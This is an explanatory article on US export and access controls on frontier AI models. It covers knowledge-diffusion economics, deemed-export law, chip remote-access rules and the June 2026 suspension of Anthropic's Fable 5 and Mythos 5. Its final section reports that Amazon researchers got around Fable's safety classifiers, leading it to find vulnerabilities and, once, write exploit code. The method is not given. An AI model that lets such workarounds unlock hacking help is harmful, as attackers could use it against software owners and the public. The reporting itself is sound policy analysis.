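# Export and access controls on frontier AI models and the international flow of knowledge

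## Why was knowledge expected to flow ever more freely?

Export and access controls on frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, are rules that limit who in the world may use these models, hold copies of them, or learn how to build them. Governments impose some of these rules by law, and the companies that develop the models impose others by deciding which customers and countries to serve. Governments care who has these models in large part because the same model can write software, summarise a contract and help to plan a laboratory experiment.

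In June 2026 a US order barred foreigners from accessing two frontier AI models, and commentators began to describe such restrictions as the end of a long-held expectation that knowledge would cross borders ever more freely. An economic theory and a fair amount of evidence supported that expectation, but popular accounts tended to leave out its qualifications.

### Why knowledge is cheap to share

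The theory starts from the fact that many people can use the same knowledge at once, which is not true of most things people buy and sell. Economists call a good rival if one person's use of it prevents another's, as with a sandwich or an hour of a plumber's time, and excludable if its owner can stop others from using it. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, built a model of economic growth on the non-rivalry of technical knowledge. Any number of factories can use a new product's design at once, and copying the design costs very little compared with creating it. A personal skill such as the ability to add is different because it is tied to one person, and training a second person costs as much as training the first.

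In Romer's example, a firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a disk drive, then builds a $10 million factory where 100 workers make 100,000 drives a year. To double its output, the firm needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but not a second design. If it had also spent twice as long on the design, it might have had a drive that held 50% more, and the two factories together would have produced three times the original storage. Output F depends on non-rival inputs A, such as the design, and rival inputs X, such as factories and workers. For any multiple λ greater than one, F(A, λX) = λF(A, X), while F(λA, λX) > λF(A, X), so doubling every input more than doubles output.

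Each additional user of an existing design adds value at almost no cost, so a barrier to its spread looks like waste. Romer's model also implies that countries grow faster when they join a larger world market, because the larger market induces more research. But a firm that sold its products for only what they cost to make would never recover the cost of designing them, so private firms will pay for research only if they can keep some of the benefit from their rivals. Romer therefore described technology as a non-rival, *partially excludable* good, and held that how excludable it is depends on both law and engineering. For example, a ban on copying can make a computer program excludable, and so can encryption. Whether knowledge spreads therefore depends on what its owners and their governments choose to do, even though spreading it costs little.

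### How knowledge crosses borders

Foreign technology accounts for 90 percent or more of productivity growth in most countries, according to *International Technology Diffusion* (Keller 2004), a survey of research on how technology spreads between countries. In 1995 the seven largest industrial economies, the G7, did about 84 percent of the world's research and development, and other countries depended heavily on what reached them from abroad.

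Some foreign knowledge arrives openly, through publications, conferences and files that anyone can send over the internet. Some arrives in traded goods. A country that imports a machine benefits from the research behind it, but Keller calls this a "relatively weak form of technology diffusion" because the buyer receives only the finished product and the technology stays abroad. Learning from foreign research is a stronger form, since it implies that people at home have mastered the technology and can build on it.

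Foreign investment also spreads knowledge. A multinational company shares its methods with its subsidiaries, and local firms may then learn by hiring their trained workers or filling their orders for better parts. VoxEU's *Thinking about offshoring and trade* describes modern commerce as a movement of intellectual property, tacit know-how, management services and key technical personnel across borders, often within a single firm.

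It is hard to establish how much knowledge each route carries. A well-known study by Coe and Helpman found that productivity in 22 rich countries rose with the research spending of the countries they imported from. Keller reran the analysis with random numbers in place of the actual import shares and got results about as strong, so the original study could not show that the knowledge came through imports. Later studies with better trade data do support a role for imports. Econometric studies have found little sign that firms learn by exporting. Earlier surveys found no substantial benefit to local firms from foreign investment, but Keller and Yeaple later attributed about 11 percent of US manufacturing productivity growth over the period they studied to it, with much the strongest effects in high-technology industries.

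### The strongest case for ever-freer flows

The trade economist Richard Baldwin made the most forceful case for this expectation in *The Great Convergence* (2016), which argues that globalisation has happened twice, for different reasons. In the nineteenth century, steam power cut the cost of moving goods, so people no longer had to live near the things they consumed. But moving ideas remained expensive. Making a complicated product takes constant contact between the people at each stage, so manufacturing gathered in factories and industrial districts in a few countries, and the know-how stayed there. *A long view of globalisation in short* (Baldwin, 2018) reports that the G7's share of world output rose as a result, from a fifth in 1820 to two-thirds in 1988.

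Cheap computing and telecommunications then removed the reason for keeping every stage of production in one place. From the mid-1980s, a company could run some stages on another continent, and the wage gap between rich and poor countries made this profitable. Companies had to send their know-how along with the jobs, because the offshore stages had to fit with everything they did at home. In about two decades, the G7's share of world output fell to half, and China's share of world manufacturing rose from under 5 percent to almost 20 percent.

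This argument is strong because it relies on companies' self-interest rather than on generosity. Companies moved knowledge because they earned more by combining it with cheaper labour. Governments had little control over this. Baldwin argued that they had been able to phase in tariff cuts over years but could not phase in the internet, and that a government that tried to slow its effects risked losing still more jobs to countries that embraced it. Keller's estimates fit this account, since the effect of distance on the spread of technology shrank substantially between the late 1970s and the early 1990s. Services then seemed likely to follow. Baldwin and Grozoubinski (2023), in *Out of the Factory and into the Back Office*, reported that between 1990 and 2020 trade in commercial services of the kind firms now buy online grew elevenfold, while trade in goods grew fivefold.

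### What stays local

Even so, Keller found no sign of a global pool of technology from which every country could draw equally. The usual explanation distinguishes codified knowledge, which people can write down and send, from tacit knowledge, which they acquire only through practice and contact. Someone who is good at solving a problem often cannot say exactly what she is doing. The philosopher Michael Polanyi, whom Keller cites, thought that such knowledge passes only "by example from master to apprentice". Transferring it is expensive even when nobody wants to hide it. In the 1970s, David Teece studied transfers between parts of the same company and found that the transfer alone accounted for almost 20 percent of project costs on average.

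Tacit knowledge spreads less readily over long distances because teachers and students have to meet. Keller (2001), in *The Geography and Channels of Diffusion at the World's Technology Frontier*, estimated that a technology's effect halves with every 1,200 kilometres. National borders seem to matter as well. Eaton and Kortum put the spread of technology within five leading research economies at about 200 times the rate between them. That ratio deserves some caution because they assumed the domestic rate rather than estimating it. Their international rate implies an average delay of about eleven years. All these figures come from industrial data of the late twentieth century, and it would be rash to apply the distances or delays to software, though the need for teachers and students to meet probably carries over better than the numbers do.

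Baldwin's full account also describes a less open flow of knowledge than its summary suggests. Companies trained the foreign workers they chose to train, and only six developing countries made large gains in manufacturing. The new flow of knowledge, in the book's words, is "very carefully controlled by the firms that own it". Baldwin compared it to a strong football team that earns money by coaching its opponents. The matches get better, but the team's interest and the nation's may no longer coincide. In notes on Baldwin's book, circulated by Case (2017) under the title *Reading*, the economist Brad DeLong accepted that G7 firms bring the know-how to a new country but questioned whether it remains theirs once it is there. The disagreement bears directly on AI. If Baldwin is right, knowledge flowed more freely in recent decades only because its owners allowed it, and they could always withdraw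 that permission. DeLong's doubt implies that withdrawing it would come too late for knowledge that had already reached another country.

The trend was no longer rising when AI controls arrived. Baldwin and Grozoubinski judged that the expansion of offshoring had ended by the mid-2010s, and Baldwin (2022), in *The peak globalisation myth*, traced the phrase "peak globalisation" to 2010. If less knowledge is crossing borders in 2026, part of the decline may have begun before any government restricted a model.

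### Using a model, holding it and knowing how to build one

A frontier model consists, at bottom, of a very long list of numbers. Developers begin with numbers that are close to random, and a training process adjusts them again and again against enormous quantities of text and other data until the model gives useful answers. This takes large numbers of specialised chips and a staff who know what to do when a training run goes wrong. The finished numbers are the model weights. They sit in a file, and whoever holds the file can run the model, given enough computing power. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. Others keep the weights on computers they control and sell API access, in which customers send questions over the internet and receive answers. (API stands for application programming interface, the channel through which one program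 calls on another.)

A control can limit use, possession or know-how. For example, a customer who buys a sourdough loaf from a bakery every morning has the use of the baker's skill. A customer who takes home a jar of the live starter has possession of it, and with flour and an oven can make the same bread indefinitely. A spoonful is enough to start a neighbour's jar. The baker can stop selling loaves but cannot take back the starter. Neither customer necessarily knows how to develop a good starter from nothing, or what to change when it fails. Most of that know-how comes from time spent in a bakery.

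*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) distinguishes between using an AI model and possessing it. A model is both information that people can inspect and copy and a tool that they can use. Publishing a model gives people both, while a service that runs on the developer's own computers lets them use the tool without getting the file. Shevlane prefers the service because he sees no safe middle ground in sharing information about a dual-use technology. Recipients either know too little to use it at all or know enough to use it for anything. For example, Microsoft researchers who feared that their chatbot DialoGPT would give offensive replies published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users who found a substitute online had full use of the model, while the rest could not use it at all. A developer can also close a user's account, but it cannot take back information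 it has shared or stop recipients from passing it on.

API access gives customers the use of a model without the knowledge needed to make one. In Keller's terms, it is a weak form of diffusion, like importing a machine. A company in Lagos or Bengaluru that built its business on an American model through an API could make excellent use of the technology but was hardly any closer to being able to make it. The popular picture of a borderless digital world did not distinguish between using a technology and being able to make it, and while access kept widening, nobody had much reason to do so.

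The comparison with a machine is imperfect in two ways. Buyers can learn from what they buy, and with AI they can do so systematically by training their own model on the outputs of a stronger one. This process, which developers call distillation, gives buyers some of the knowledge behind the stronger model. Unlike an imported lathe, a model also often produces knowledge about other subjects, such as an explanation of chemistry or the location of an error in a proof. Losing API access has little effect on a country's ability to build models, but it may slow the country's learning in every field where people had come to rely on the models' answers.

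### The claim of a reversal

Hani Okoroafor, an informatics adviser, wrote in the Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay in June 2026 that people had assumed for decades that any technology that reached the market would eventually become available to everyone, as the personal computer and the internet had. The essay opens with a software engineer in Lagos who loses access to a leading AI system because of where he lives and the passport he carries. Okoroafor argued that governments were starting to treat machine intelligence as a strategic asset, a doctrine the essay calls "intelligence nationalism". If it prevailed, the world might divide into societies with sovereign access to advanced AI and societies that depend on outsiders for it.

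Utkarsha Mahajan, a doctoral scholar in Pune, went further the same month in the Indian magazine The Week. Mahajan described an "algorithmic iron curtain" and concluded that isolated national systems were permanently replacing the open internet. The evidence included American companies blocking users in rival countries, China limiting foreign travel by leading AI scientists, and European rules leading firms to delay products there.

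Both pieces are opinion articles, and neither measures a flow of knowledge before and after. Okoroafor's is the more careful, with most of its forecast in the conditional, and it concedes that states never let nuclear or advanced weapons technology spread freely. Mahajan's examples are real restrictions of quite different kinds. Blocking an account limits use. Keeping a scientist at home limits know-how. A product that arrives late in Europe because of copyright and audit rules is no export control at all. A claim this broad is hard to test whole, but it does commit its proponents to four more specific predictions:

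- Legal access narrows. Fewer people and countries may lawfully use the best models, download weights or receive technical knowledge than could do so a few years earlier.
- Diffusion lags lengthen. A diffusion lag is the time between a capability's first appearance and its general availability elsewhere, and under a true reversal it should grow.
- Research across borders declines, with fewer joint papers, foreign hires and visits, and less open publication of methods.
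- Countries duplicate one another's work. More of them pay for sovereign AI, meaning AI that no foreign government can switch off, and so bear again a design cost that, on Romer's reasoning, the world needed to bear only once.

A government can greatly narrow legal access without lengthening the lag, if developers elsewhere reach the same capability independently or by distillation. The lag is probably the better measure of knowledge flow, because a rule shows only what a government intended. Duplication is also hard to interpret. Keller's survey found that countries absorb foreign technology better when they do their own research, so a national model that looks wasteful beside the best American one may still leave its builders better able to learn from abroad.

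## How can using an AI model count as an export?

US export law has long covered both goods and know-how, so an American company may need a licence to ship a machine abroad, email its blueprints or explain them to a foreign engineer. It is less clear that the law covers the use of an AI model by a customer in another country, who sends a question and receives only an answer. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department treated such use as an export for the first time, but several lawyers who examined the decision doubted that the law covered it.

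### What the law covers

*AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) explains that three US departments share the work of controlling exports. The State Department licenses weapons, the Treasury enforces sanctions, and the Commerce Department controls "dual-use" items, which are commercial products that also have military or similar uses. Commerce gets this power from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations. Congress wrote the Act broadly and left BIS a good deal of room to interpret it.

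According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, an exporter must first find out whether the regulations apply to an item. They apply to goods, software and "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use another item. They do not apply to fundamental research, or to information and software that the owner has made public without limiting further distribution. The exclusion for fundamental research, which goes back to a Cold War policy, covers work in science, engineering and mathematics whose results are ordinarily published, as long as the researchers have not accepted secrecy for commercial or security reasons. A professor who publishes a new method of training AI models can therefore teach it to students of any nationality, but an AI company that keeps the same method secret cannot rely on either exclusion.

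There must also be an export, which can mean sending or taking an item out of the United States. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country also counts, and the law treats it as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Lawyers call this a deemed export. A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. Releasing technology means letting someone inspect an item in a way that reveals the technology, or sharing the technology in speech or writing. So if an Indian engineer on a work visa reads controlled design files in a Texas office, her employer has exported them to India.

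Many exports need no licence. BIS publishes a Commerce Control List that sorts sensitive items into numbered categories, and whether an item needs a licence depends on its category and destination. An item that isn't on the list may still need one because of who will receive it or what they will do with it. For example, one rule restricts exports for military-intelligence purposes in a group of countries that includes China, Russia and Venezuela.

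BIS can also bypass the list by sending a single company a confidential "is informed" letter, which immediately requires it to get a licence for certain transactions. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, often before it wrote a public rule. The chipmaker Nvidia received such letters in 2025, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. BIS can act quickly this way partly because the letters need fewer approvals. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July 2026 that they do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications (S&P Global, 2026).

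### Software used over a network

In January 2009 BIS responded to a request by deciding that the export regulations did not cover renting out computing power over a network, because the provider ships no goods, software or technology to the user. Learn Export Compliance's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud* explains that if a customer used the rented computers to send a controlled blueprint abroad, the customer would be the exporter and the provider would not have to police such exports. In 2014 BIS reached the same conclusion about an online store whose customers used every feature of a program without downloading it.

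AI companies sell API access in much the same way. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) lists three such opinions, including one from 2011. It reports that companies relied on them widely and that BIS still had them on its website at the end of June 2026. A company that exports nothing has little reason to ask its customers their nationality. This may help explain why Anthropic, which received the June letter, could not reliably separate its foreign users from its American ones.

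The comparison with older cloud services is not perfect. A customer in 2009 rented a computer to run her own program on her own data, while a frontier model can give its user information she never had, such as a working method of breaking into a computer system. The opinions are only the agency's reading of its own rules, and agencies change their readings. But a company that had followed the opinions for years could fairly expect public notice of a change.

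### The first control on model weights

Weights fit export law more easily because they are a file that someone can send, but Commerce was slow to control them. The 2018 Act requires officials to consider three things before they control an emerging technology: how far other countries have developed it, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether a control would limit its spread abroad. Cremean argues that the agencies had held back because many controls on AI software would be ineffective, partly because so much of the software is open to everyone.

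The Biden administration made the first attempt in January 2025, in a rule known as the AI Diffusion Framework. Most of the rule concerned chips, but it also created a category numbered 4E091 for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. A chip that performs a million billion operations per second would need more than 3,000 years to reach 10^26, and 10,000 such chips running at full speed would need almost four months. The control on weights was worldwide, as the law firm Hogan Lovells noted, so it applied to allies as well as rivals.

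Open weights were exempt. The practical reason, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos but Major Questions Remain*, is that nobody can contain a file once its developer has published it.

The control on weights never took practical effect. On May 13, 2025, two days before the general compliance deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework because it "would have stifled American innovation". The text stayed in the regulations, unenforced, until BIS formally removed it in November 2026. The category for model weights therefore still existed in June 2026, but Commerce relied on other provisions. The category would have been of little use to Commerce anyway. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), points out that customers who use a model over an API never receive its weights, so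 a control on weights alone would mainly have affected Anthropic's own foreign employees.

### Does an answer release technology?

The June letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before it exported or transferred its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person anywhere. As legal grounds, Commerce cited the rule on military intelligence and a section of the 2018 Act that allows "interim controls" on emerging technologies essential to national security. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials feared military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

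Before the letter became public, Rozenshtein wrote that the legal framework was at least plausible, but that how plausible depended on whether Commerce meant to control the weights, the dangerous material the models could write, or any access to the running models. Anthropic understood the order to cover all access, the reading critics have found hardest to defend.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out the objection in most detail. A deemed export requires a release of technology or source code. BIS's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) explains that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not one either, because it does not reveal the technology. Someone who uses Fable types a question and reads the reply without seeing the model's weights or source code. The essay concludes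 that calling this exchange a release of the model's technology is "a considerable stretch".

Commerce could reply that access to a model amounts to release because the model can be distilled. Anthropic itself has often warned that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek distil its models. The essay responds by comparing distillation to reverse-engineering ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run a converted version called object code, which people mostly cannot read. With enough effort, an engineer can recover source code from object code, yet the regulations expressly exclude object code from deemed exports. If that possibility does not make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to an AI model one.

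The comparison seems right about the wording of the rule, but it leaves open how much a determined laboratory could learn from a model's answers. A court might care about that, since Cremean found that courts have usually upheld the government's export decisions. But distillation takes bulk access, so this concern would support a limit on how many questions one customer may send much better than a ban on a Canadian lawyer who sends twenty a day.

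A different theory avoids the problem of release by focusing on the model's answers, which plainly reach the user. If "technology" means information needed to develop or use a controlled item, then an answer that explained how to build a controlled hacking tool might itself be technology. Rozenshtein considered this arguable. The Harvard Law Review essay objects that Commerce named the two models but did not mention particular answers or the controlled items they might help to build. Mayer Brown also pointed out that Commerce named no such items. The theory also justifies filtering dangerous answers better than it justifies banning all answers. A total ban would make sense only if Anthropic's filters did not work, and the government and the company disagreed about whether they did.

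In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Dilyn Loveless defended the government's position by arguing that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is exactly the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. This is true, but in the familiar cases the recipient ended up with the technology, either in a file or as knowledge. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia are a closer precedent because they already cover certain cloud-based services. But the Treasury acts under a different statute, and it is far from clear that Commerce can adopt its reading.

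Other objections concern the breadth of the order and the way Commerce made it. The rule on military intelligence applies to particular countries, yet Commerce used it to require a licence for every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis to fears about foreign intelligence services, but found no precedent for a worldwide requirement on that ground. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the Act requires before the department identifies an emerging technology. They also asked whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability. Kessler answered part of this in testimony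 the following month, saying that there had been no interagency review and that, in Kessler's view, the law did not require one.

The letter's wording may also have been a problem. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* quotes Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, calling it "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all". On this view, Anthropic may have withdrawn its models to comply with a restriction the letter did not impose.

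Free speech comes into the dispute mainly through exclusions that Congress and the agencies have already written. The sanctions statute bars controls on "informational materials", and the export regulations exclude published information. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, both exclusions reflect the First Amendment's protection of free access to information, and the one for published information gives Anthropic a plausible way to avoid the controls. That seems optimistic, because Anthropic had sold the public access to Fable but had never let anyone copy or pass on the software. The exclusion would protect a developer of open-weight models much more securely. The informational-materials argument has a different problem, which is that Commerce did not use the statute it relies on.

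At least one lawsuit has raised these questions. Legion, a legal technology company with developers in Canada, sued on June 23 after losing access to Fable. It argued that no existing export category covers access to a model hosted in the cloud, as TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reported, and it also raised the informational-materials argument. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which restored access but left the legal question unresolved. Politico's report on the dispute, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump's Anthropic Restrictions May Be Illegal* (2026), warned that an unchallenged order could encourage Commerce to restrict foreigners' use of ChatGPT and Gemini in the same way. In July Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A company that expects such a letter may well change its plans even if its lawyers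 believe they would win in court.

### Controlling access through the chips

Companies also rent the chips on which they train and run models, and BIS has a stronger legal basis for restricting this kind of access. An interim rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restricts remote access to advanced chips by attaching a condition to the chips themselves, which are physical goods that cross borders. The rule does not treat the remote access as an export.

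According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule also applies if a data centre later changes its business. An operator that imported chips for a local bank and then decides to rent them to a Chinese company may need a licence at that point, even if it had no part in the original sale.

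Computing power counts as significant above 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The threshold equals about 760 of these chips. At full speed, they would need around four years to perform the 10^26 operations that defined category 4E091. A Chinese company below the threshold can run models and do useful research, but it would struggle to train a frontier model from scratch.

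BIS counts data centres that share work and data over a network as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing a large customer's work among linked buildings. Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The same rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might divert them, but it excludes many companies with US headquarters. The public can comment until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the counting method to draw attention.

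The rule applies only when there is an export or a transfer abroad, so it does not seem to cover a Chinese company that rents chips located in Virginia. The Remote Access Security Act would close this gap by amending the 2018 statute to let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items directly. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but it was still pending on June 30. If it does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

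Critics of the June letter argue that the House would hardly have passed this bill if BIS already had the power it claimed. The bill is reasonable evidence for their view but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power an agency already has. The Act would not restrict any AI model by itself. BIS would still have to decide which models to control, and it has just deleted the only category it ever wrote for model weights. Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could use 0Y521, a holding category on the control list, to publish technical thresholds that every developer could check in advance.

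### One model, four cases

Suppose it is early December 2026. An American company has trained a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations and runs it on computers in Virginia. BIS has not sent the company a letter.

A French student in Boston asks the model for help with a chemistry assignment. She is on a student visa, so she is a foreign person, and any release of controlled technology to her would count as an export to France. Under the cloud-computing opinions there has been no release, so the company needs no licence. Under a letter like the one in June, the company would need permission to answer her but not her American roommate, even if she reached the model through a tutoring app. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned businesses in June that they might have to check every internal tool that passed foreign employees' requests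 to the two models. If Commerce relied on the theory that answers can be technology, what she asked would also matter, because an explanation of textbook chemistry is published information and a newly discovered way into a bank's computers is not.

The company then copies the weights to a server in Paris so that its European customers get faster replies. This is clearly an export, even if the company owns the server and only its American staff can open the file. Under the framework of January 2025, it would have needed a licence or an exception. Now that 4E091 is gone, no category written for model weights requires one. The company still has to check that the export is not for a forbidden user or purpose, and BIS could still send it a letter requiring a licence.

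If the company instead publishes the weights for anyone to download, they count as published software and the export regulations no longer apply to them. An engineer in Shanghai can then run the model on her own computers for as long as she likes. So the law is most permissive about the kind of release that shares the most, while in June a single question from the student would have required a licence. There are good reasons for this, since nobody can recall a published file and limits on publication raise the most serious free-speech problems. But it means export law keeps a model's weights in the country only if the developer also wants to keep them private. This is close to Baldwin's point that knowledge travelled when its owners allowed it to.

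A firm in Singapore with a parent company in Shenzhen decides to build a competing model. Buying advanced chips would require a licence because of where its parent is, and BIS (2026) confirmed in guidance dated May 31 that this requirement predated the Diffusion Framework and remained in force. Renting chips used to be easier, because BIS had said in 2009 that selling computing power was not an export. Under the November rule, whether a licence is needed depends on the size of the order. If the firm is the data centre's only customer of this kind and rents 500 H100s, it uses about 7.9 million units and stays below the threshold. If it rents 1,000, it uses about 15.8 million, and whoever supplies or transfers the chips for that purpose needs a licence. Two linked sites with 500 chips each count the same as one site with 1,000. Unlike in the student's case, the nationality of the firm's engineers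 is irrelevant, but the data centre has to find out who owns the firm.

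## What happened when the United States barred foreigners from two models?

On June 2, 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department sent its letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asked AI developers to show the government their strongest models before releasing them. The order dealt mainly with hacking, since a model that finds flaws in software can help people repair that software or attack it. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the order set up a voluntary partnership between the government, AI developers and the operators of critical infrastructure, and was expressly not intended to create a system of licences or permits.

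Officials would have up to 30 days to examine each model. Trump had declined to sign an order on May 21, and 30 days was less than some in the industry had expected, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*. The order left most of the details for later. Agencies had until August to create a formal process for assessing models' cyberattack capabilities, and HSF Kramer noted in late June that the government had not yet published the procedures, the standards or the definition of a "covered frontier model". Anthropic released its next models a week after Trump signed the order. It could ask the government to examine them, but there was no agreed test.

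### The release of June 9

*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's own account of the affair, explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use Anthropic's models to find and fix flaws in their own software. Glasswing had started in April with an earlier model, Mythos, which some later accounts confuse with Mythos 5.

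Fable's most important safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic set them to block a good deal of legitimate work too. They stop ambiguous requests, such as a search for vulnerabilities that might be for defence, and a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless. The margin is meant to ensure that someone who gets past the classifiers will usually get only an answer to one of these probably harmless requests, which is of little use to an attacker. Anthropic said at the launch that probably no developer could make a model proof against every jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards.

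The government saw Fable before the public did. Anthropic says that US officials, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private groups spent thousands of hours trying to break its safeguards, and a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release, as Dawn reported. Several people told Fox Business that Anthropic knew officials were treating the release as a first trial of the June 2 order (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

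Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already poor. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply chain risk", a designation no US company had received before. Anthropic was contesting the label in court. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), citing the Washington Post, also describes a quarrel about Glasswing. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, to get access to Mythos. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that it quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked.

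### From a phone call to a shutdown

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, set off the events that followed. Its researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards and reported it to Anthropic. On June 11, according to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials that was supposed to be about something else. The officials urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day and added that the hacking abilities of every developer's frontier models were a concern. According to The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*, at least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning.

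Accounts of what happened on Friday, June 12, conflict. An official told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. According to The Decoder, the 90-minute deadline came with the formal letter instead. Anthropic recorded receiving the letter at 5:21 p.m. and had taken both models offline by 10 p.m.

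In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before making either model available to anyone abroad or to a foreign person anywhere, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if it failed to comply. The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees, including those in the United States. Permanent residents do not count as foreign persons, so a German engineer with a green card could lawfully have kept using Fable, but a German colleague on a work visa could not. Anthropic's other models stayed available to all its customers.

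Lutnick's letter barred only foreigners, but Anthropic shut the models down for everyone, including Americans, because the order took effect at once and the company had, in its words, "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Many people use a model through another company's app, so the developer may not know who they are, let alone their nationality. It is hard to say how far officials expected a complete shutdown, but any developer with a large public service would probably have had the same difficulty that evening.

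### Why did officials act?

The Amazon researchers' prompts had led Fable to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Fox Business reported that the workaround gave access to the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic disagreed in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same night. It called the finding "narrow" and said that the flaws were minor, already known, and within the reach of other public models.

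Anthropic tested this claim over the next two weeks. It found that its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, could all identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable. All the models it tried, at least eight, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the one flaw, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest. If these results are right, what Amazon found gave a Chinese intelligence service nothing it couldn't already get from a Chinese model.

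Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and the tests covered only what was in Amazon's report, not what a more determined user might have got out of Fable by the same method. But the security expert Katie Moussouris, who read the report at Anthropic's request, called the government's response wildly disproportionate and described the technique as one that defenders use. Anthropic also says that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the original safeguards and their replacements and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the finding would be awkward for the department, which had issued the ban.

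Officials talked to reporters more about Anthropic's behavior than about the flaw. A senior official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" in responding had led to the controls. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, wrote on X that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Another official told Politico that the administration had spent hours "begging" Anthropic to cooperate and had turned to export controls only when that failed, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. A source close to Anthropic disputed a claim that Amodei had been out of reach at a wellness retreat. The source said there was no retreat, that executives were in touch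 with the White House within 15 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

Some of this may be less contradictory than it sounds. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei resisted requests to pull Fable voluntarily. A company can refuse to withdraw a product and still be willing to repair it. Ninety minutes is enough time to switch a model off but hardly enough to train and test a new classifier, so "fix it or withdraw it" would in practice have meant withdrawing the model that afternoon.

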